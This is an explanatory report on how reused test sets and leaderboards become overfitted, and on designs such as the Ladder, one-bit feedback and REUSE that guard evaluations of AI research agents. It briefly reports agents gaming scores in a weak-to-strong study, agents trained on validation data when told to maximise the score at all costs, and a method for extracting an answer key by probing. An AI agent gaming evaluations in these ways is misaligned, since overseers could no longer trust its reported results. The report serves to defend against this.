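Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, shows competitors their scores on one part of the hidden test data during a contest and ranks them on the other part at the end. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how competitors often reported that these public scores were inflated. Kaggle's main defences were to limit how often people could submit and to round the scores.

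A competitor can inflate such scores without learning anything about the task. Suppose the correct answers are yes or no, and the competitor submits 200 sets of random guesses for 1,000 items. The best set will score about 54%. If the competitor instead keeps every set that scored above 50% and takes a majority vote on each item, the vote will score about 60% on those items but 50% on new ones.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder releases a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a fixed margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of one point, the displayed score can change only about 100 times, however many submissions the competitor makes, which keeps the number of possible score sequences small. Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's worst-case error grows with the cube root of log *k*, where *k* is the number of submissions. Under Kaggle's method, it grows with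 the square root of *k*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the Ladder's error by about 1.3 and that of Kaggle's method by 10.

When Blum and Hardt attacked both leaderboards, Kaggle's quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. They also ran the Ladder on real submissions from a Kaggle contest, and its leaderboard was very close to Kaggle's. The restriction therefore did no visible harm, but that contest had little overfitting to prevent.

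The guarantee weakens if a competitor opens several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A laboratory would have the same problem if it ran nine agents in parallel, gave each its own ladder and let them share findings. It can avoid the problem by keeping one running best for the whole team, because the nine agents then count as a single competitor in the proof.

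### Why years of reuse did little harm

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues closely followed the original procedures to collect new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. If researchers had fitted their models to the old test images, some of the progress measured on those images should have disappeared on the new ones.

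Accuracy fell on the new images, but the models stayed in almost the same order. Each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to more than one point on the new ones, which is the opposite of what overfitting would produce. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier study of CIFAR-10 alone, also found that tuning models on the test error had not led to overfitting.

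According to Bertran and colleagues, a 2019 meta-analysis by Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions and also found little sign of substantial overfitting.

Researchers have proposed several explanations. Mania and colleagues argued that when models make similar errors, one is less likely to outscore another by luck. Test sets are harder to overfit when their questions have many possible answers rather than two. People may also respond mainly to clear improvements, which would have roughly the same effect as using the Ladder. Bertran and colleagues prefer a fourth explanation, that successful methods can be described in a few words and so can't contain much information about particular test items.

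Bertran and colleagues also cite less favorable evidence from a 2025 reanalysis by Schneider and colleagues of automatic searches for model settings. In those searches, overfitting to the validation data was common and usually mild, but sometimes bad enough that a search chose settings worse than the defaults.

These studies also mostly concern people. An agent can make far more attempts and may game the scores, as agents did in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, where capping the number of submissions had little effect. The newer designs also restrict the content of each reply.

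### One bit per attempt

Bertran and colleagues reduced the Ladder's feedback to one bit. After each attempt, the agent learns only whether its new model beat the best so far on the validation set. The researchers set limits on both attempts and improvements in advance. In their main setting, a run ends after 50 attempts or seven improvements, whichever comes first.

The margin of error depends on how many histories could have led to the current model. The first attempt always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. By the *j*-th improvement, the other *j* − 1 could have come at any of the remaining 49 attempts, so the number of histories is the number of ways to choose *j* − 1 items from 49. Bertran and colleagues divide the 5% error allowance equally among the seven improvements and put both figures into Hoeffding's inequality. With 5,000 validation items, this gives:

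| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1,906,884 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

All seven margins hold at the same time with 95% confidence. For classifiers, a sharper inequality narrows the margins when accuracy is far from 50%. At 94% accuracy, the last interval runs from 2.5 points below the measured value to 2.0 points above it.

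The researchers must choose both budgets before the run, so this kind of reuse still needs a registered plan. The guarantee would not hold if they looked at the history first and then picked the budgets that gave the narrowest margin.

The budgets also prevent an agent from extracting the answer key one item at a time. If an agent could submit predictions for yes-or-no items, it could change one, ask whether the score improved, and learn that item's correct answer. With 5,000 attempts it could recover the whole key. A limit of seven improvements reduces the gain to about seven items, or 0.14 points.

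### Results on eight datasets

Bertran and colleagues tried the one-bit ladder with Claude Opus agents on eight tasks, including predicting income from census data, recognising images, training a small language model and training a reward model on human preferences. On all eight, agents that received one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better than agents that received full scores, when tested on data the agents had never seen.

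This result counters the practical objection that an agent can't search well without seeing scores. The agents seem to have chosen mainly between approaches with large differences, so being told only "better" or "not better" was enough. But they also had plenty of labelled training data. In the weak-to-strong study, the evaluation server was the agents' only source of correct answers, so one-bit replies would probably have slowed those agents much more.

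The agents that saw full scores didn't overfit either, even over several hundred attempts on some tasks, so the ladder's guarantee against overfitting was mostly unnecessary in these experiments. On the five classification tasks, where the guarantee applies, the validation score differed from the score on unseen data by at most 1.9 points.

To test whether successful methods are simple, the researchers had a language model compress each agent's strategy into a prompt of 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A fresh agent received the prompt and the training data, but not the validation set or the first agent's code. It came within 5% of the original result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. One recipe for training a language model had about 30 non-default choices and still worked after compression to 16 tokens, but performance collapsed at eight tokens.

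Serious overfitting appeared only when the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs. Many agents then trained on those examples. Of the 102 checkpoints, 38 were overfitted. A fresh agent with a 128-token description failed to reproduce the results of all 38, and of 6 of the other 64. An auditor could therefore use this test to detect blatant overfitting. The experiment did not cover subtler overfitting, which is harder to detect.

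The guarantee has two gaps. First, a language model may have seen the validation data during its training, which the ladder does not control. Bertran and colleagues excluded pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet, but acknowledge that only data newer than the language model would rule out this exposure. Second, the guarantee applies to a trained model, not the training recipe, so it doesn't rule out seed picking.

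### REUSE and its error budget

In their study of self-improvement loops, Sun and colleagues propose REUSE, a framework that also tests whether each accepted change is a real improvement. In each round, an agent proposes up to *K* candidates. REUSE compares them with the current program on a fixed evaluation set and reveals to the agent only which candidate it promoted, if any. With 95% confidence, every promotion in the whole run is a real improvement.

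The comparison uses only the items on which the two programs differ. A candidate that is no better would win at most half of these items on average. REUSE promotes a candidate only if that many wins would be very unlikely to come from flipping a fair coin for each item.

How unlikely depends on the share of the error budget that the round receives. With a total error allowance α, the share for each candidate in round *t*, after *p* earlier promotions, is:

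δ = α × 1/(*t*(*t* + 1)) × 1/((*p* + 1)(*p* + 2)) ÷ (C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*^(*p* + 1))

The first two fractions divide the budget over rounds and over numbers of promotions, and each set of fractions sums to at most 1. C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways *p* promotions could have been spread over the earlier rounds. The power of *K* counts the possible winners of those promotions, with one extra factor for the candidates in the current round. Unlike alpha spending in clinical trials, REUSE allows the candidates to change, because its budget covers every history that could have produced them.

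Sun and colleagues also give an approximate formula for the smallest true gain that the test can reliably detect, where *d* is the share of items on which the two programs differ:

smallest gain = √(2*d* × ln(2/δ) / *n*)

The table applies both formulas to an evaluation set of 2,000 items with 10% disagreement and α = 0.05.

| | Round 1, one candidate | Round 20, three promotions, eight candidates per round |
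|---|---|---|
| Share for the round | 1/2 | 1/420 |
| Share for the number of promotions | 1/2 | 1/20 |
| Possible histories | 1 | 969 × 8³ = 496,128 |
| δ | 0.0125 | 0.0000000000015 |
| Smallest detectable gain | 2.3 points | 5.3 points |

The actual test is slightly easier to pass than these figures suggest. With 200 differing items, a candidate needs at least 119 wins in the first case (a measured gain of 1.9 points) and 150 in the second (5.0 points). But a candidate that truly improves the program by 2 points would have almost no chance of passing in round 20. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of similar tests, the threshold has to rise at about this rate to stop an adaptive agent from eventually forcing a false promotion.

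### The live test of REUSE

In the forest-cover experiment, REUSE accepted 97 changes over 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples, and all of them brought a real gain. The same was true of every change it accepted with 10,000 examples. Under rival rules, up to 20.7% of accepted changes brought no real gain. REUSE's final programs improved by an average of 7.02 points, almost the same as the 7.04 points under the simplest rule.

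Much of this success came from a separate development set of 20,000 labelled examples. The agent improved a draft on those examples, and REUSE tested the draft on the evaluation set only once it was clearly better on the development set. In a later set of ten runs, REUSE ran about four such tests per run. By the fourth test, after three promotions and with one candidate each time, the smallest detectable gain would be 3.1 points at 10% disagreement, well below the 5.3 points in the table. Sun and colleagues also tried a version that queried the evaluation set every round, which averaged one promotion per run instead of about three.

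An ordinary significance test also removed most of the false promotions. One rule showed the agent full scores but promoted a candidate only if it passed a test at the 5% level, with no correction for repeated use. It made 4 false promotions out of 193, or about 2%. REUSE's zero out of 97 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so the experiment can't show that REUSE is more reliable in practice than this simpler rule. The advantage of REUSE is its guarantee, which would matter more against an agent trying to exploit the scores.

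A further experiment shows that the test itself helps prevent false promotions. Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples and loosened the screening, so that more bad candidates reached the test. REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no gain and promoted 47 others, none of them falsely. Without the test, the same procedure made six false promotions in ten runs.

REUSE is much weaker at measuring total improvement. It adds up a cautious lower bound for each promotion, and in the ten later runs this total averaged 0.74 points, although the programs had actually improved by 6.4 points. Directly comparing the first and last programs can give a higher bound on the same data, but the bound must still allow for all the possible histories. If the two programs disagreed on 15% of 2,000 fresh examples, a one-time comparison could typically support a claim of about 5 points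 of improvement.

### Several criteria at once

The Ladder, the one-bit version and REUSE all rely on a single definition of "better". In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied what happens when users weigh several criteria differently, as they do when comparing language models on mathematics, coding, safety and cost.

Suppose model A has error rates of 10% and 90% on two tasks, model B has 40% on both, and model C has 90% and 10%. A is best for someone who cares only about the first task, B for someone who weighs the tasks equally, and C for someone who cares only about the second task. A leaderboard with one score changes only when a model sets a record, but allowing many weightings lets far more submissions be the best under at least one of them. Each new winner reveals a little more about the test items.

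Allouah and Duchi prove that ranking submissions on several criteria can remove the Ladder's advantage. For a fixed number of criteria, the required test set size grows only in proportion to log *k*, where *k* is the number of submissions, but it grows exponentially with the number of criteria. With about log *k* criteria, the required size reaches the order of √*k*, the same as for answering arbitrary adaptive queries. This holds even if the leaderboard names only the winner and shows no scores. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log *k* but multiplies √*k* by about 32.

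The result depends on letting users mix the criteria in any proportion. If they compare models on one criterion at a time, the penalty reaches √*k* only when there are about as many criteria as submissions.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four public collections of language model tests. They took two existing models and created thousands of "routers", each of which sent every question to one model or the other at random. After seeing the feedback, the attacker combined the successful routers by majority vote, much as in the attack on Kaggle's leaderboard. Under single-score feedback, the attacker saw a score only when a router set a new overall record. Under multi-task feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier router was at least as good on all of them and better on one.

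The score gap is the largest difference during a trial between the best published score and the best score on held-out items. The table shows the 90th percentile of this gap over 250 trials. A false win means the final router ranked first on the reused items but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Reused items | Score gap, single score | Score gap, multi-task | False wins, single score | False wins, multi-task |
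|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 3.9 points | 6.4 points | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 7.2 points | 10.5 points | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 3.5 points | 11.9 points | 61% | 100% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out items. On HELM Capabilities, the attacker saw the results of about 1,000 routers under multi-task feedback but only about two under single-score feedback.

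Single-score feedback also produced false wins in about half of all trials. This version released exact scores for any improvement, however small, whereas the real Ladder requires a margin. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, false wins fell to 8% under single-score feedback and 67% under multi-task feedback. Larger margins reduced false wins further but began to hide genuine improvements.

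These were deliberate attacks, with 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. Allouah and Duchi say they do not know how often ordinary model development runs into the problem. The reassuring ImageNet results don't answer this question, because ImageNet researchers were mostly competing on a single accuracy figure. An AI agent could also easily make thousands of submissions.

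### What safety evaluations can satisfy

The guarantees for agents hold only if the test items are fresh draws from the relevant population, the replies contain only a decision, and there is one definition of success. Safety evaluations usually have trouble with each of these conditions, though some of it is avoidable.

Fresh draws are difficult because particular people wrote the jailbreak prompts in a test set, and real attackers will try other things. Single use doesn't solve this problem, but it does make it easier to use items written after the agent's language model finished training, since the holder needs them only once. A set used once also has less time to leak than one reused for years.

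Decision-only feedback conflicts with how safety researchers work. They read the conversations in which a model misbehaved to find out what went wrong. A single conversation reveals much more than one bit, so if they then advise the agent, the guarantee no longer applies. They can read conversations from the search data instead, as long as neither they nor the agent sees anything from the protected set except the decision. The search benchmarks in Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures would not have qualified as protected sets, because the agents saw a score for each one.

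The requirement for one definition of success is easier to meet. A laboratory can fix one rule before the search, such as requiring a method to reduce deception without making the model refuse more harmless requests. The agent then learns only whether a method satisfied the whole rule. If the rule contained five measurements, Bertran and colleagues' largest margin would rise from 4.7 points to about 5, because the number of possible histories would hardly change. Sun and colleagues leave the use of safety and cost as secondary measures to future work, so nobody has yet tested such a rule with REUSE.

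Test set size may be the biggest obstacle to these designs. The hidden benchmarks in the alignment study had about 200 items on average. At that size, the one-bit ladder's margin starts at about 12 points and reaches 23 by the seventh improvement, which is too wide for most purposes. Under the same inequality, a single-use test on 200 items has a margin of just under 10 points.

Limited feedback therefore works best during the search for methods, when a team has thousands of inexpensive test items and one automatic score. Single use remains the safer rule for a verdict that others will rely on, such as a decision to release a model. This is especially true when the test is small, when users care about several criteria, or when outsiders can't check what the agents and their operators saw.

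A team can also combine a one-bit ladder with a sealed test that it runs once at the end. With 6,000 items, it could use 5,000 for the ladder and 1,000 for the final test. Hoeffding's inequality gives the final test a margin of 4.3 points, which is slightly better than the ladder's 4.7 points after seven improvements, even though the final test uses a fifth as many items.

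## What single use costs in time and data

Retiring a test set after one evaluation takes time, uses up labelled data and rules out some later analyses. Psychologists and economists have measured some of these effects in research done by people, but nobody has done so for research done by AI agents. The best substitute for now is a worked budget.

### Review times for registered reports

The delay is longest when reviewers have to approve a plan before the data exist. *Pre-results Review at the Journal of Development Economics* (Foster, Karlan and colleagues) describes the journal's trial of registered reports. The journal received 46 proposals between April 2018 and July 2019 and had decided on 30 of them. A decision took 70 days on average, compared with 77 for ordinary full-length papers in 2018.

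The average understates the wait for successful proposals, because the journal rejected 25 proposals after an average of 57 days but took 136 days to accept five, including authors' revision time. This review also delays data collection, whereas ordinary review happens after a study is finished. Foster and colleagues advise authors to submit at least three months before they collect their main outcome data, and ideally six months to a year. They expect the second review to be faster, but the journal had not yet received a completed paper.

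PCI Registered Reports, a free reviewing service, tells authors to expect the first round of review to take four to eight weeks. In Cardiff University's *Registered Reports Community Feedback*, 30 of 36 authors who had used the service reported at least two rounds before acceptance in principle. They still rated the speed of this stage at 4.6 out of 5. Schmalz (2019), who had limited experience with Registered Reports, estimated that the format adds six to nine months before data collection can start.

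A holder who scores a frozen method has much less to do than these reviewers, who judge whether the question matters and often ask for a different design. If the data and scoring program are ready, the holder might need only a day.

### The workload of preregistration

Preregistration without prior review has no waiting period, but someone has to write the plan. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* (Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) covered 355 psychology researchers, 299 of whom had published preregistered studies. The respondents rated preregistration's effect on nine aspects of their work from 1 to 7, where ratings below 4 meant harm and those above 4 meant benefit.

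The experienced group rated the analysis plan 6.01, the hypotheses 5.63 and the experimental design 5.34. They rated work-related stress 3.73 and total project length 3.07, so they thought preregistration made projects somewhat longer. Even so, 88% would recommend it. These ratings can't be converted into days. The group included only people who had published a preregistered study, which leaves out anyone who tried preregistration and gave up.

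*Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related studies and found that the preregistered ones did not take longer to publish. This may be because most of the extra work comes early. *Lessons learned*, from a neuroimaging centre, says that a preregistration resembles a journal paper without the results, so writing one mostly brings forward work that the authors would do anyway. The preregistered studies also typically had larger samples, which cost more but give more reliable answers.

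*Pre-Analysis Plans* (2021) has the most direct figures on how long a pre-analysis plan takes to write. It reports a 2018 survey sent to 664 researchers in two networks that run field experiments, 155 of whom replied. The most common answer was two to four weeks, and more than a quarter of respondents spent over a month.

Plans often had gaps even after this much work. In a sample of 195 plans, 68% gave the exact statistical model, 25% specified how the researchers would handle missing data, and 8% specified how they would handle outliers. Fourteen of the resulting papers used a different model from the one in the plan, and only one disclosed the change.

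### How detailed a plan should be

Economists disagree about how much of an analysis to fix in advance. Olken (2015), in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans*, argues against trying to plan for every possible result. If a paper has ten follow-up tables, each can show a positive, zero or negative result, and each result determines the next question, a complete plan would have to list 3^10, or 59,049, possible regressions. Olken also looked at 18 recent field experiments in leading economics journals. The median paper compared three treatments with a control group on four main outcomes, which allows 531,441 combinations of results.

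Olken's more serious objection is that readers may discount anything the plan left out. In medicine, a surprising result can lead to a new confirmatory trial. Most such follow-ups in economics will never happen, because funding is too limited: the US National Science Foundation spent only about $100 million on all social and economic sciences in 2013. Olken therefore prefers a plan that fixes one or a few primary outcomes, the statistical model and the control variables, and leaves the rest open.

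Olken also doubts that economists fish for results often enough to justify stricter rules. Olken calculates from one study of published p-values that a nominal 5% false-positive rate is really about 7%. We can't assume the rate is as low for search loops, which pick the best result by design.

Banerjee, Duflo, Olken and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *In Praise of Moderation*. They argue that the basic fields of the economics trial registry are usually enough. Writing a long plan takes time away from testing the survey questions and checking the randomisation, which the same few people have to do in the last weeks before an experiment starts. Banerjee and colleagues suggest publishing the planned results in a short separate report, so that the paper can follow what the researchers learned.

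Banerjee and colleagues accept that more detail is worthwhile when subgroups matter, when an outcome can be measured in many ways, or when someone involved has a stake in the result. A more sceptical paper, *Pre-analysis Plans Have Limited Upside, Especially Where Replications Are Feasible*, gives more importance to repeating the study.

The final test of an agent-found method avoids most of these difficulties. It has one metric, one baseline and one comparison, so the confirmatory part of the plan can be short. A laboratory could also write default rules for crashes, faulty items and random seeds, and use the same rules for every search. Only 3% of the plans in *Pre-Analysis Plans* relied on such rules. The rules need to be precise, because a laboratory that wants its method to succeed has the sort of stake Banerjee and colleagues describe.

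### The missing measurements for agents

None of these studies measures how much a commitment slows an agent. Fujimura comes closest, giving an agent 12 hours to draft a paper and two more to respond to an AI reviewer. But these were time limits, and every agent had to record its plans before its experiments, so there are no runs without that requirement for comparison.

Researchers rarely report costs of any kind for agents. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, cites an audit of well-known agent benchmark papers that found cost was the weakest part of their reporting. The papers disclosed almost nothing about the cost of running the models.

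A laboratory could measure the effects of a registered final test directly and fairly simply by randomly assigning searches to run with or without one, then comparing the hours spent, the money spent and the number of methods that still worked on new data.

### An illustrative budget for 50 searches

The numbers in this budget are assumptions. A laboratory runs 50 agent searches a year. Each search lasts 48 hours, the limit in Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, and produces one frozen method. A holder compares each method with the baseline on the same items, and exactly one of the two is right on 20% of them. The earlier REUSE example used 10%, which would roughly halve the figures below.

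The plan uses a one-sided 5% test with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of a given size. If *d* is the share of items on which the two differ and *g* is the gain, the required number of items is about:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (*d* − *g*²) / *g*²

Detecting a 5-point gain takes about 500 items, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 3,100. Fresh test sets for 50 searches a year would therefore require about 25,000 items for the larger gain or 155,000 for the smaller. If MIDRC's sequestered collection held about 14,000 patients in 2023, as its 80/20 split implies, it could supply 28 of the 500-item tests or four of the 3,100-item tests, less than a year's worth in either case.

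If a method's true gain is 5 points, a test that only has to show a gain above zero needs 500 items. If the plan requires the lower confidence bound to reach 2 points, the test needs about 1,360.

Labelling could cost more than the search. If a person paid $30 an hour takes five minutes per item, each item costs $2.50, so a set of 500 costs $1,250 and a set of 3,100 costs $7,750. The search would cost about $960 at the rates in Anthropic's study, not counting the GPUs. Items with answers that a program can check would be much cheaper to label, while those that need a radiologist would cost far more.

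The delay depends on how quickly the holder returns each verdict. If the laboratory waits for each verdict before it starts the next search, a one-day wait turns a two-day cycle into a three-day one, and 50 cycles take 150 days. A four-week wait makes each cycle 30 days long, so the laboratory completes 12 searches a year. By comparison, adding 136 days to a two-year field experiment makes it 19% longer.

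### Rejected methods, repairs and lost analyses

Some good methods will fail by chance. Suppose 20 of the 50 methods have a true gain of 5 points and the other 30 have none. With 500 items per test, on average 16 of the 20 good methods pass and four fail, while one or two of the other 30 pass. Raising the power to 90% would let two more good methods pass, but each test would need almost 40% more items. Methods with smaller gains are more likely to fail. One with a true gain of 2 points would pass the 500-item test only about a quarter of the time.

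The laboratory can't tell which four of the roughly 32 methods that failed are good. Retesting all of them on new sets would take about 16,000 more items. This would recover about three of the four, but one or two more worthless methods would probably pass too.

Repeating a test spoiled by a bug also takes new data. If the team finds bugs that spoil ten of the 50 tests only after seeing the results, the ten replacement sets take another 5,000 or 31,000 items. The team can avoid many of these losses by first running the complete evaluation program on search data.

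If the evaluation program saves every answer during its one run, researchers can still do some of the follow-up analyses that a sealed set would otherwise rule out, as it did in Modgil's study.

Saved answers don't help with questions that need a new run, such as whether the method still works without one of its components. An agent could easily run dozens of such experiments, but confirming each result would require another fresh set. This is similar to Olken's problem of unaffordable follow-up trials, but the shortage is of labelled items rather than research grants.

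### Ways to reduce the cost

The table shows how many items the same 50 searches would need under different rules.

| Rule | Items to detect a 5-point gain | Items to detect a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh set for every method | 25,000 | 155,000 |
| A fresh set for every method, with one interim look | 20,000 | 123,000 |
| Five batches of ten methods, with a stricter threshold | 4,600 | 29,000 |
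| Five batches of ten methods, each tested at the 5% level | 2,500 | 15,500 |
| Tests for only five methods | 2,500 | 15,500 |

The simplest way to save data is to run a final test only before the laboratory deploys a method or publishes a claim about it. If five of the 50 methods get that far, the laboratory needs a tenth of the data. The other 45 remain unconfirmed, which does little harm as long as nobody treats them as established. When the laboratory publishes a result, it should still report how many searches it ran and how it chose the five.

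Testing methods in batches saves as much data without leaving any method untested. The holder opens one set, scores ten frozen methods on it at the same time, and retires it, so no method can have adapted to another's results. At the 5% level, the expected number of false passes is the same as with separate sets, but false passes are more likely to occur together because an unlucky result for the baseline helps all ten methods. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% per method limits the chance of any false pass in a batch to 5%.

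The ten methods can share a test set only if they are for the same task. Anthropic's ten alignment failures needed ten different benchmarks, so the winning methods could not have shared one. Batches can also add delay. If the laboratory runs about one search a week, the first method in each batch waits about nine weeks for the tenth.

An interim look saves less data but works for a single method. The holder first scores a random half of the items. The method passes early if its one-sided p-value is below 0.9% and fails early if it is behind the baseline. Otherwise, the holder scores the other half and applies a final threshold of 4.7%. This stops about half of the worthless methods at the halfway point and lowers the chance of detecting a real gain by less than one percentage point. After an early stop, the unopened half stays sequestered and the holder can use it in another test.

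With the assumed mix of 20 good and 30 worthless methods, one interim look saves about a fifth of the data. As in a drug trial, the developers should not learn the interim result unless the test stops at that look.

Simulators can provide unlimited fresh items in fields such as fluid dynamics, and programs can generate some kinds of mathematics problem. But an agent's shortcuts would still work on these items, as they would on any fresh set from the same source, so the laboratory would also need some real data.

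To avoid delay, the laboratory can keep searching while a test is pending. If each verdict takes four weeks, 50 two-day searches in a row would finish in 100 days, and the last verdict would arrive on day 128. If the laboratory stopped for each verdict, the same work would take 1,500 days. However, 14 more searches would finish while the laboratory waited for the first verdict. If they all built on a method that then failed, the laboratory might have to repeat them, so it is safer to start them from the last confirmed method.

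The holder can also prepare the test items and reserve computing time while the agent is still searching. If this preparation took less than 48 hours, scoring would be the only remaining delay. PCI Registered Reports overlaps work in a similar way through scheduled review. Researchers submit a one-page summary, and the service books reviewers for a particular week at least six weeks later. The researchers write the full proposal in the meantime.

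### Whether faster agents strengthen the case for testing

One view is that a fixed delay holds up more work when agents are fast. A four-week wait is a small part of a field experiment, but an agent could complete 14 searches in that time. If the laboratory can easily reverse a change, such as a training setting in a small experiment, it may be better to adopt the method, watch how it performs and drop it if it fails.

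The opposing view is that false discoveries matter more when candidates are easy to produce, because a laboratory can then afford to try less promising ideas, and a smaller share of its methods will be good. If 20 out of 50 methods are good, about 91% of those that pass the final test are real improvements. If only five are good, the figure falls to 64%, and if the laboratory adopted all 50 without a test, only 10% would be real improvements. Vaccaro uses similar reasoning to argue for preregistering experiments that are easy to run.

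A worthless method can also waste much more effort than it took to find. Engineers may spend weeks adapting it to a large model, and later searches may start from it.

Held-out tests can also save good methods that people would have discarded. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents developed algorithms for data on Quran recitation. The first study had no held-out data, so the researchers could not tell from the scores whether an algorithm was better or just overfitted. They expected the solution from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to transfer poorly, and they registered their hypotheses before a second study. The core of the Codex algorithm transferred best to held-out data.

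The case for testing is stronger when a mistake would have serious consequences, and delay is less of an objection when the holder works quickly. Most of a four-week wait would probably go to scheduling and preparation, which a holder can shorten or do in advance. The need for labelled items is harder to reduce, especially for 2-point gains, where even the rules in the table that use the fewest items need 15,500 a year.
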